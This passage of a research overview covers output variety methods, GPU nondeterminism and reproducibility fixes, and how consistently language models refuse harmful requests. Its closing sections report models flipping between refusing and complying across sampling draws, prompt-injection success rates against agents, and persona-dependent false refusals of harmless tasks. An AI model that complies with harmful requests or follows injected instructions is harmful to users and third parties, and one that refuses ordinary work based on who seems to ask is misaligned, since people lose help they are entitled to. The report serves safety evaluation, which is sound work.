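| Version | Chat | Stories | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.61 | 10.08 | 8.21 |
| Model picks from its own list | 5.34 | 6.75 | 5.46 |
| Model decides without a list | 5.73 | 7.50 | 5.50 |
| Each question answered independently | 7.96 | 8.40 | 8.09 |
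| One list of complete plans | 7.61 | 8.20 | 7.54 |

When the model picked at random from its own list, variety on chat fell by half because it kept choosing options near the middle. It did no better than a model that made each decision without writing a list. The lists therefore helped only when something other than the model chose from them.

Making each choice depend on the earlier ones helped with chat and stories but hardly at all with images. This may be because setting a story in ancient Rome suggests plots that would never appear on a general list, while a picture's lighting and camera angle can be chosen separately.

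They also tried to get the same effect by choosing almost evenly among the most probable tokens. On GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, they raised the temperature to 3 and allowed only the top ten tokens at each step. Variety on chat was 3.28, compared with 10.08 for Gacha Decoding on the same model. With twenty tokens allowed, hardly any stories met the quality standard.

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, so it gives the clearest evidence of where the variety comes from. The table shows the change on GPT-OSS with 128 answers.

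| Method | Chat, sampled | Chat, greedy | Stories, sampled | Stories, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding | 10.08 | 9.62 | 9.44 | 9.20 |
| Personas | 4.64 | 4.64 | 6.71 | 6.58 |
| String from outside | 3.35 | 3.08 | 5.12 | 4.74 |
| List prompting | 7.62 | 4.71 | 1.93 | 0.06 |

The methods that receive external random input lost little. List prompting lost a lot on chat, as expected when four identical requests return the same 32 answers. On stories it collapsed because the long greedy replies often turned into nonsense.

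Because Gacha Decoding needs little token entropy, it may avoid the loss of variety that usually comes with further training. Geng and colleagues tested five Qwen 3.5 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. As the models got better at following instructions, direct sampling became less varied on chat and images, while Gacha Decoding became more varied on all three tasks. Lists and personas gave mixed results.

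The trend may not hold across model families. On chat, with 128 answers, Gacha Decoding scored 11.65 on Inkling, 11.29 on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen, 10.61 on Opus, 10.08 on GPT-OSS and 8.24 on GPT-5.5. A model's ability to follow instructions is evidently not enough to predict how varied its lists will be.

### Why the papers disagree about strings

In Misaki and Akiba's tests, random strings gave more variety than any other method tested. In Geng and colleagues' tests, strings were far behind lists and personas on chat, and often only a little better than direct sampling. Whether the model writes the string itself or is given one can't explain much of this disagreement, since the two versions scored 6.19 and 6.00 when Misaki and Akiba compared them.

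The number of answers matters more. Suppose one method picks at random from 10 equally likely ideas and another from 100. With 8 answers, the first gives 5.7 different ideas on average and the second 7.7, so the methods look fairly similar. With 256 answers, the first gives 10 and the second 92. Misaki and Akiba collected 8 answers per question, while Geng and colleagues collected 256 or 512.

They also measured variety differently. NoveltyBench adds a full point for each answer its classifier labels substantially different, while the Vendi score rises only slightly for an answer that resembles the others in meaning. Two fables about different animals learning the same lesson might count as two on NoveltyBench but only slightly more than one on the Vendi score. The competing methods also differed, since Misaki and Akiba's NoveltyBench tests did not include lists or personas.

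The models probably matter as well. Most of Misaki and Akiba's evidence on variety comes from DeepSeek-R1, and they found that models choose more evenly when they reason for longer. Zhang, Xin and Zhong tested self-written strings on four other models, with twenty answers per question. On NoveltyBench, strings gave fewer distinct answers than direct sampling on all four, for example 4.7 against 15.3 on GPT-5-mini. A lack of reasoning can't fully explain this, because GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering. Strings did better than direct sampling on some poetry tests, so the result varies with the task.

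Zhang, Xin and Zhong also estimated how much of the variation in the string or outline reached the answer. Their *transmission score* is

$$T = \frac{I(Y; Z \mid X)}{H(Z \mid X)},$$

where $X$ is the request, $Z$ the string or outline, and $Y$ the answer. The bottom of the fraction measures how varied the strings or outlines are, and the top measures how much of that variation shows up in the answers. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the score was 0.003 for strings and 0.55 for outlines on chat requests.

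Part of the gap comes from the measure itself, because a model that used a 150-bit string to make one perfect coin flip would pass on only 1 bit in 150. Misaki and Akiba had also found that models of this size often handle strings badly. The low score is therefore weak evidence of what a stronger model would do, but it supports the point that a random item is useful only if the model can turn it into a decision.

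### What the dice cost

Gacha Decoding needs seven model calls for each chat answer or story, and nine for each image prompt. Geng and colleagues point out that, on chat, about 55 of its answers are as varied as 256 from list prompting. But those 55 take 385 calls, while the lists take eight. The list calls are long, but so are the menus of options that Gacha Decoding writes for every answer. For short answers, lists therefore need much less compute to reach a given level of variety, as long as they can reach it. For stories, the extra calls are easier to justify, because only 19 percent of the Opus stories from lists met the quality standard.

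The even odds are a different kind of drawback. Direct sampling gives Osric with probability 1.9 percent, which is the model's estimate of how well the name fits. If the software lists the four names and rolls a four-sided die, he comes up 25 percent of the time. A novelist may like that, but nobody can use these frequencies to judge how confident the model is, or to decide a mathematics problem by majority vote. In the refund example, where denial also had a probability of 1.9 percent, software that rolled the same die would deny a quarter of all customers.

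The odds also depend on how the model divides its list. If it lists Victorian London, Edwardian London, wartime London and ancient Rome as settings, a fair die will place three stories in four in London. The software could use a weighted die instead, perhaps with probabilities that the model writes out, as in Verbalized Sampling. This would bring back some of the model's biases, and with them some of the repetition that the dice were meant to remove.

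## Reproducing an answer exactly, and what it costs

Software can log the option chosen by a dice roll, just as it can log a sampler seed. But on most servers, a second run from the same log often doesn't reproduce the answer word for word, even with the temperature set to zero.

### From a rounding error to a different word

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model's scores come from very long sums, and many servers compute them in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

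*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes the variation to changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. The operations that produce a model's scores normally add numbers in a fixed order, but that order can change with the batch size. The paper rejects the common explanation that the order depends on which part of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first when it adds numbers in parallel. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits.

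*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request arrives alone, the GPU splits the sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If four requests arrive together, each unit can take whole requests, and the sum becomes $((a+b)+c)+d$. Both orders are correct, but the last digits can differ. The server would give exactly the same answers if it received the same group of requests, but the user can't see the other requests, so the answer seems to change for no reason.

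Horace He had Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answer "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs gave 80 distinct texts, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When He switched to batch-invariant operations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

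### How often a token flips

A greedy decoder picks the token with the highest score, so rounding can change its choice only when the top two scores are nearly equal. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model alone and in a batch of 32, and compared 32,640 steps. The top token changed 62 times, always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

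A flip is rare at any one token but likely somewhere in a long answer. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that 0.3 to 1.3 percent of greedy steps flipped across five open models and three sets of problems. Even at 0.3 percent, half of all answers would contain a flip within about 230 tokens, and after a flip the model generates the rest of the answer from different text.

Models that reason at length are therefore affected most. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across the 12, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or less than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 percentage point.

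A developer who tests only one input length can also wrongly conclude that a system is perfectly repeatable. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave a small model inputs of 384 tokens, batching shifted the gap between the top two scores at about 54 percent of steps in batches of 8 or 16, but never in batches of 32. With inputs of 512 tokens, the gap never shifted at any batch size they tried.

### Which source of variety breaks more easily?

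Most studies compare texts, but Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at every step, over 50 runs of each configuration. About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. The large variations were in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, on all four models and all four kinds of GPU tested.

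Softmax explains the pattern, since the raw scores moved by similar amounts everywhere. In a choice between two tokens at temperature 1, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the leading token's probability $p$ by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

This is $0.25\,\delta$ when $p$ is 0.5 but $0.01\,\delta$ when $p$ is 0.99. A developer can therefore use the probabilities from a single run to estimate how fragile an answer is.

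Suppose Ingrid's score is 0.02 above Clara's under the trawler captain persona. A rounding shift of 0.06 in Clara's favour makes greedy decoding return Clara, even though the log shows the same persona. If Ingrid leads by 0.5, a shift of that size doesn't change the answer.

Seeded sampling has no such safe zone. With no persona, Clara's stretch of the stick ends at 0.637, so a dart at 0.640 hits Thomas. If rounding raises Clara's score by 0.02, her stretch grows to 0.642 and the same dart hits her, even though she led Thomas comfortably in both runs. *DiFR* (2025) warns that numerical noise can change the sampled token even when the seed is the same.

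The next table gives the chance that a shift of 0.06 changes the chosen token, assuming there are only two tokens and the shift is equally likely to favour either. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured a median shift close to this between different types of GPU.

| Gap between the scores | Leading token's probability | Greedy decoding | Seeded sampling |
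|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.04% |

Greedy decoding concentrates the risk in a few near-ties, while seeded sampling spreads it over every uncertain step. The totals may be about equal. Cooper and colleagues found that, among gaps below 0.1, small ones are about as common as larger ones. Suppose this even spread continues for the first few units, with a share $\rho$ of all steps in each unit. Greedy decoding changes when the gap $g$ is smaller than $\delta$ and the shift goes the wrong way, so its average rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\delta$. For seeded sampling, the average rate is

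$$\rho\,\delta \int_0^\infty p(1-p)\, dg = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\delta,$$

because $p(1-p)$ is the slope of $p$, which rises from one half to one as the gap grows. The result is only rough. Sampled text also tends to wander into places where the model is less certain, so in practice seeded sampling may break somewhat sooner. Either way, a recorded seed of either kind guarantees the same text only if the arithmetic repeats exactly.

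### Making the arithmetic repeat

Horace He solved this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they always add numbers in the same order. This makes them slower, because they can no longer use the fastest order for each batch size. Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better attention kernel.

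SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, built its deterministic mode on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that the mode causes an average slowdown of 34 percent with SGLang's two faster attention backends. In 50 trials of each test, the normal mode gave as many as 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one. To make sampling repeatable, SGLang computes Gumbel noise from the request's seed with a hash function (a fixed scrambling rule), so the noise doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Because of the slowdown, LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

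The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the workload. Zhao and colleagues tested three large models and found that batch-invariant kernels cut tokens per second by up to 74 percent.

The existing modes are not fully exact either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested SGLang's mode and the similar one in vLLM, another open-source server program. They varied the batch size, how the server divides a long prompt, and whether it reuses stored work from earlier requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched bit for bit in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had some mismatches in every kind of comparison, and one vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons across batches. The tests compared raw scores, so many of the mismatches would not have changed a token.

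Qin and colleagues wrote their own server program and used automatic proof tools to verify that its scores don't depend on such choices. The program passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. It generated tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

All of these modes slow down every request on the server, including those that don't need repeatability. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) avoids this by checking the output afterwards. The server first generates tokens the usual fast way. For a request that needs exactness, it then recomputes the recent tokens in a pass of fixed size, where the order of addition never changes. If a token differs, the server keeps the text before it, takes the recomputed token and continues from there.

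With eleven concurrent requests, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the eleven had to be exactly reproducible, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole group to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 produced 911. Even when every request had to be reproducible, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads.

Chu and colleagues save more by checking only the steps where the top two scores are close. On two ordinary models they checked 15 to 19 percent of steps, which roughly halved the delay that full checking adds. On a reasoning model they checked half of all steps. They chose the threshold by trial on a set of math problems, so a flip at a wider gap could in principle go unchecked. The rule is also designed for greedy decoding. A sampler that uses Gumbel noise would have to compare the two highest scores after adding the noise.

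CoRun, a method from Zhao and colleagues, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes the batch size. Most kernels give a request the same result in any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each new prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. Each request keeps its own random number generator, so seeded draws also repeat. CoRun produced 15 to 324 percent more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, the dummy entries waste computation when there are few requests, and with a single active request CoRun was slower than the vLLM mode at batch sizes above 64. It therefore suits large jobs such as running a benchmark, rather than a chatbot with little traffic.

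### Would more digits be enough?

The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven significant digits. When Yuan and colleagues used it, the variation on AIME disappeared for the 7-billion-parameter model, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and computation of a 16-bit format. Their alternative, LayerCast, saves memory by storing the model in 16 bits and converting the numbers to 32 bits for each calculation.

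Using more digits also helps when the hardware changes. Batch-invariant kernels alone don't solve this problem, because different types of GPU can add in different orders. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of GPU. In the ordinary 16-bit format, greedy decoding produced a different text on at least one type for 31 to 100 percent of problems. With LayerCast, this happened for no more than 0.51 percent. Their own method, ReproFuse, also keeps the order of addition the same in the largest calculations. With ReproFuse, only one problem in the whole test differed, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

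*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) argues that matching every bit is stricter than necessary, since errors do no harm until they are large enough to flip a token. That is right for any single step, but Cooper and colleagues found near-ties at every scale. About 1 percent of steps had a gap below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had one below 0.001. Ten times the precision therefore gives about a tenth as many flips, but no increase in precision eliminates them. That is probably good enough for someone reproducing one short answer, but an evaluation that generates millions of tokens is likely to include a tie close enough to flip.

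Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to keep its top two scores further apart. This cut flips by 35 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percent. The training would help greedy decoding with a conditioning seed, but it also puts more probability on the model's first choice, so ordinary sampling would probably give less variety.

### Rented models

People who use a model through a company's service can't install any of these fixes themselves, and with the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google they can't control the temperature either.

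*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's sampler seed as it worked in 2024. The company promised only "mostly consistent" answers and sent a fingerprint with each response to help developers notice changes in its systems.

A conditioning seed still works on such a service, because it is part of the prompt, but it can't guarantee exactly the same answer. The vendor draws new sampling noise for each request, and the batch size changes. Sending the trawler captain's request again will usually give a similar answer, but the name may not be Ingrid.

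Developers can get around part of this by making the important decisions outside the model. If the software picks the name Ingrid and tells the model to use it, the heroine will almost always be Ingrid, even if every sentence in the story changes. In the outline experiments described earlier, answers written from one fixed outline were more alike than answers written from the request alone.

The log then has to contain the finished plan, because the die roll alone isn't enough to reproduce it. In Gacha Decoding the model writes the list of options, and a second run may list them differently, so the seventh option could be an attic in one run and a lift shaft in the next.

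The log must also include everything the software adds to the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, which acted as an unintended conditioning seed in their test. When the test ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs. That difference disappeared when the date was fixed.

### Is the same text the right goal?

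Joshi and colleagues think exact repetition is the wrong goal for most uses. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over answers, and that a system that always returns one of them hides the rest. They distinguish three kinds of stability, which He's Feynman test can illustrate.

- **Bitwise determinism** means that all 1,000 texts are identical.
- **Distributional reproducibility** means that individual texts may differ, but "Queens, New York" and "New York City" keep the same frequencies from one set of runs to the next.
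- **Semantic stability** means that the content stays the same. The two birthplaces pass this test, because Queens is part of New York City.

They want developers to aim for distributional and semantic stability. In their view, testing with a single greedy answer rewards models for memorising benchmarks, hides abilities that show up only over several attempts, reduces many lines of reasoning to one, and misses rare but dangerous answers.

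For the claim about benchmarks, they tested 17 models on four language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They rewrote the questions in three ways without changing the correct answers. Their score divides a model's average accuracy on the rewritten questions by its accuracy on the originals. Depending on the task, Claude scored 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling. Most other models also scored higher with sampling.

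But the sampled score came from a majority vote over ten answers and the greedy score from a single answer, so the experiment compares voting with not voting. Ten answers drawn with recorded seeds, on a server with exact arithmetic, would give the same votes and could be reproduced bit for bit. Their points about abilities and reasoning are also good reasons to sample more than once, and the gains from voting described earlier support them, but they aren't arguments against exact arithmetic.

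Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler always give the same scores and tokens. This definition allows random draws as long as the seed is part of the input. Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism as excluding sampling, which makes the conflict between sampling and reproducibility look larger than it is.

Suppose a developer runs the character request with sampler seeds 1 to 1,000. With exact arithmetic, running them again gives the same list of names, and seeds 1,001 to 2,000 give a new sample from the same distribution. The developer gets varied names and can still repeat run 412 to find out why it produced "Osric".

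Exact arithmetic even helps with distributional reproducibility. The 992-to-8 split in the Feynman test came from the mix of batch sizes during those runs, and a busier server might have produced a different split. Yuan and colleagues warn that this numerical noise also adds to the spread between sampled runs, so researchers may overestimate how uncertain a model is.

Reinforcement learning needs both randomness and exactness. The model learns from its own sampled answers, but the program that generates them and the program that trains on them often compute slightly different probabilities. In He's experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless he corrected for this difference. When the two programs computed probabilities that were identical to the bit, training went smoothly without the correction. Joshi and colleagues accept exactness for this purpose, and for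 debugging and regression tests. They still object to making it the default, and the slowdowns support that objection.

Seeded sampling preserves the distribution only if different requests use different seeds. According to *Break Step* (2026), vLLM gives each seeded request its own generator, started from that request's seed. If a developer sets the seed to 42 for every request, every answer gets the same noise at the same step, so a token that gets a large boost at step 40 of one answer gets it at step 40 of all of them. *Break Step* reports more than 16,000 pairs of a token and a step locked together in this way, in thirteen streams of text that shared one seed. Each answer looks normal on its own, so a developer could easily build a whole training set before noticing.

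## Whether a model refuses consistently

The decoder samples a chatbot's refusal token by token, like any other answer. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of starting its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" and a 10 percent chance of starting with "Sure". Most users who send that exact request then get a refusal, and a few get help. A *decision flip* is a change between refusing and complying when only the randomness changes. Safety tests often send each request only once, which can't reveal a flip.

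### How often models flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured flips on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampler seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, compliance, or partial help with warnings.

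The *Safety Stability Index* of a request is the share of its answers that have the most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{comply}})}{20}.$$

The index is 1 if all 20 answers agree. One request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliant ones, so its index is 0.5. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. The table gives percentages of the 876 requests.

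| Model | Labels differ across all 20 answers | Unstable | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 18.4 |

The study's headline result, the 18 to 28 percent in the first column, mixes temperatures, so part of it comes from the change in temperature rather than from random sampling. The last two columns compare five seeds at one temperature, which is closer to what a user of a service with fixed settings would see. All the columns also count a move from refusal to partial help as a flip. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average over the four models fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

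Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the flips at temperature 0 need another explanation. One is numerical nondeterminism: Llama wrote the same text on all five greedy runs for 73 percent of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18 percent. Another is the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at temperature 1 and so added sampling noise to the measurement. The judge gave different labels to identical texts for 9 of the 154 requests on which Qwen 2.5 wrote the same text five times. A second judge model agreed with the first on 89 percent of answers. Counting only the answers on which they agreed lowered the flip rate from 26.8 to 17.5 percent, but this also discards borderline answers where the model's behavior may really have varied.

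Instability is concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Of these 112 requests, 89 percent were unstable, and the model complied 46 percent of the time. By comparison, 22 percent of hacking requests were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the pattern makes sense because training probably gives a model clear examples of how to handle self-harm and much less guidance on song lyrics. Switching between refusing and complying also does less damage when the request is for lyrics than when it is about a weapon, so the overall rate of instability is a better guide to inconsistency than to danger. The rate may not hold for larger models, which the study did not test.

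### Does a higher temperature make failures more common?

Flips rose with temperature on all four models, yet the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent. Larsen suggests that some of the answers at higher temperatures were too incoherent to help anyone. Flips can also rise while the average failure rate stays the same. Suppose that at temperature 0 a model always complies with the same 4 harmful requests out of 100, and at temperature 1 it complies with 8 of the 100, each half the time. The average failure rate is 4 percent at both temperatures, but the number of requests that flip rises from zero to eight.

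In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) measured average failure rates on four models, including GPT-4o, using 90 requests and up to 100 answers to each. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the rate barely changed on three of the models but fell from about 8 to 3 percent on GPT-OSS 20B. That fall is less surprising given that the study counts gibberish as a failure and GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6 percent of its answers at temperature 0. In a separate calibration run, a small Gemma model's failure rate rose from 5.5 percent at temperature 0 to 7.6 percent at temperature 1.

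Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety matters most. The evidence supports using them to make decisions more consistent, but there is much less reason to think they make bad answers rarer.

### One failure in a hundred

Suppose a model fails on a certain request in 1 percent of draws, where failing means helping when it should refuse. If every attempt uses fresh noise, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

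$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n.$$

This is 5 percent for five attempts and 63 percent for a hundred.

Now suppose the server computes the sampler seed from the text of the request and the arithmetic repeats exactly. The same text then always gets the same answer, so if the first answer is a refusal, the other 99 are the same refusal. But about one such request in a hundred gets noise that leads to a failure, and that request fails every time anyone sends it. Changing a word in the request changes the seed and draws new noise.

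| Each request has a 1% failure rate | At least one failure in 100 attempts | Fails on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 63% | practically never |
| Seed fixed by the text, same wording | 1% | 1% |
| Seed fixed by the text, new wording each time | 63% | practically never |

A service that receives 10,000 different harmful requests of this kind can expect about 100 failures with either method, but fixing the seed makes the failures repeatable. A developer can then reproduce a failure and check whether a change to the model removes it, and a tester who has tried a request once knows what every later user will get from the same wording. However, a wording that fails once will also fail for everyone who copies it.

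Unlike a fixed seed, greedy decoding removes rare failures and makes common ones happen every time. If the first word settles the decision, a greedy decoder always refuses when the chance of "Sure" is 1 percent and always complies when it is 60 percent. The decision can also depend on later tokens. Broadwater found that at temperature 0, for every model, fewer requests got through 100 draws without a failure than got through three draws without one.

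The 63 percent applies to a single request with a 1 percent failure rate, not to a benchmark whose average failure rate is 1 percent. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 requests to two small models five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run.

| | Answers that failed | Requests that failed at least once |
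|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 draws | 7.50% | 771 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 150 draws | 7.54% | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, 5 draws | 0.63% | 84 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, 150 draws | 0.63% | 290 |

Five draws gave an accurate average but missed at least half of the requests that could fail. If Gemma's failures had been spread evenly over all the requests, about 3,500 requests would have failed at least once in 150 draws, but only 290 did. Most requests are evidently much less likely to fail than the average suggests, and a few are much more likely to.

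Rare mistakes by the judge also add up over 150 draws. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, 14 percent of safe requests will seem to fail at least once. Of the Qwen requests that passed the first five draws, 16 percent failed later, so some of those failures may be false alarms. The share for Gemma was only 3.8 percent, so the judge must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of Gemma's safe answers. The judge agreed with a human rater on 80 percent of a sample of 200.

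Testers don't have to send every request 150 times. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict which apparently safe requests were likely to fail, using each request's wording and the results of the first five draws on other requests. The 10 percent it ranked as riskiest contained 25 percent of Qwen's hidden failures. Choosing the requests most similar in meaning to known failures did nearly as well.

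### Repeated tests on the largest models

The big developers now repeat their safety tests, but they mostly publish averages, which don't show how consistently a model refuses a given request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports running 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, without the extra safeguards of the public service. The model refused 90.3 percent of the time. If it was equally likely to comply with each request, it would have complied with about 39 of the 61 at least once in the ten runs. But the average would be the same if it had complied with about six requests every time and always refused the rest.

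The refusal rate also depends on details of the test. In July, Anthropic reported an 89.0 percent refusal rate for Claude Opus 5 on its ten-run coding test. In September, after updates to the evaluation, the same model's rate was 83.6 percent. That 5.4-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four models in the July results.

Anthropic reports results by number of attempts for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Against Claude Fable 5, the outsider succeeded 0.6 percent of the time with one attempt, 4.9 percent with ten and 6.5 percent with fifteen. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0 percent. If Fable 5 had been equally vulnerable in every scenario, fifteen independent attempts would have succeeded 8.6 percent of the time rather than 6.5, so its failures seem to cluster in certain scenarios. The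 attempts used many different attacks, so these figures reflect differences between attacks as well as sampling noise.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a stricter score for conversations in which an automated attacker tries to get harmful help. When the attacker has $n$ attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A model that failed independently in 1 percent of attempts would score 99 percent with one attempt and 37 percent with a hundred. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a similar test of correctness, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model scores 92.4 percent.

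### Refusals that depend on who seems to be asking

A conditioning seed is part of the model's input, so a persona used as a seed can change how often the model refuses, just as the trawler captain changed which name the model was most likely to give.

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), an early measurement, varied the user's favorite American football team in the prompt. ChatGPT refused political requests most often for fans of the Los Angeles Chargers.

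*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models with 15 personas that specified a gender, race, religion or disability. The models used greedy decoding, so the differences came from the input, not sampling noise. The tasks were harmless, so every refusal was a mistake. The table shows how often some of the models refused to rate how offensive a text was.

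| Model | No persona (%) | With a persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 | 0 |

Refusal rates also differed between personas. Averaged over models and tasks, they were 14.7 percent for a Black person, 12.3 percent for a white person and 4.3 percent for a man. Some of these refusals may reflect reluctance to play a role more than caution about the content, since the count included replies that began with phrases such as "as an AI".

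The newest Llama and Qwen models hardly refused at all, though Gemma 2 refused more than its predecessor. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, and that the choice of model and task matters more. That fits the averages, but a developer who added personas to Gemma 2 9B would have seen false refusals rise from almost none to one in eight.

*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of seed. Llama 3.1 8B filled in a survey about abortion stigma as each of 627 personas, with three sampler seeds. It refused for 8.3, 10.2 and 8.8 percent of the personas with the three seeds. The differences between groups of personas were far larger. The model refused at least once for 8.1 percent of white personas and for 75 percent of those whose race was "Other". Refusals were strongly associated with every demographic variable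 in the study, though a figure as extreme as 75 percent can occur by chance in a small group. The model sometimes gave a reason taken from the persona, for example that the request involved a minor.

The person shown in a picture can also affect whether a model refuses. *VISTA* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL refused to answer 35 percent of questions about the person shown when that person was Black and 51 percent when the person was Asian. Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rate varied by a similar amount, while four other models refused at most 2.2 percent of questions for any group.

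All of these models are small or fairly old. The closest evidence for a current model concerns the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 99.53 percent with the one used on claude.ai. Anthropic wrote parts of that prompt to prevent harmful responses, so a random persona would probably have much less effect, but what the model refuses clearly still depends on the rest of its input.

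Developers sometimes want a model's refusals to depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk, and the model applies separate rules to users believed to be under 18. A program that adds a fifteen-year-old persona for variety might accidentally trigger the rules for minors.

Averages can hide the effect of a persona, just as they hide the effect of a request. Suppose software picks evenly from ten personas, and the model fails on 10 percent of draws with one of them and never with the others, for an overall failure rate of 1 percent. If the software assigns each user a persona permanently, one user in ten sees a failure in about one attempt in ten, and the rest never see any. A tester would have to try each persona separately, which would turn Anthropic's 610 malicious coding runs into 6,100. The studies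 above all used meaningful descriptions, so they are little help in judging how much a meaningless string changes the refusal rate.

### Refusing before randomising

Software can make an initial decision about whether to refuse based only on the request. It sends the request, without a persona or random plan, to a checker that makes no random draws. If the checker rejects the request, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the software adds the persona or plan, and the model writes an answer.

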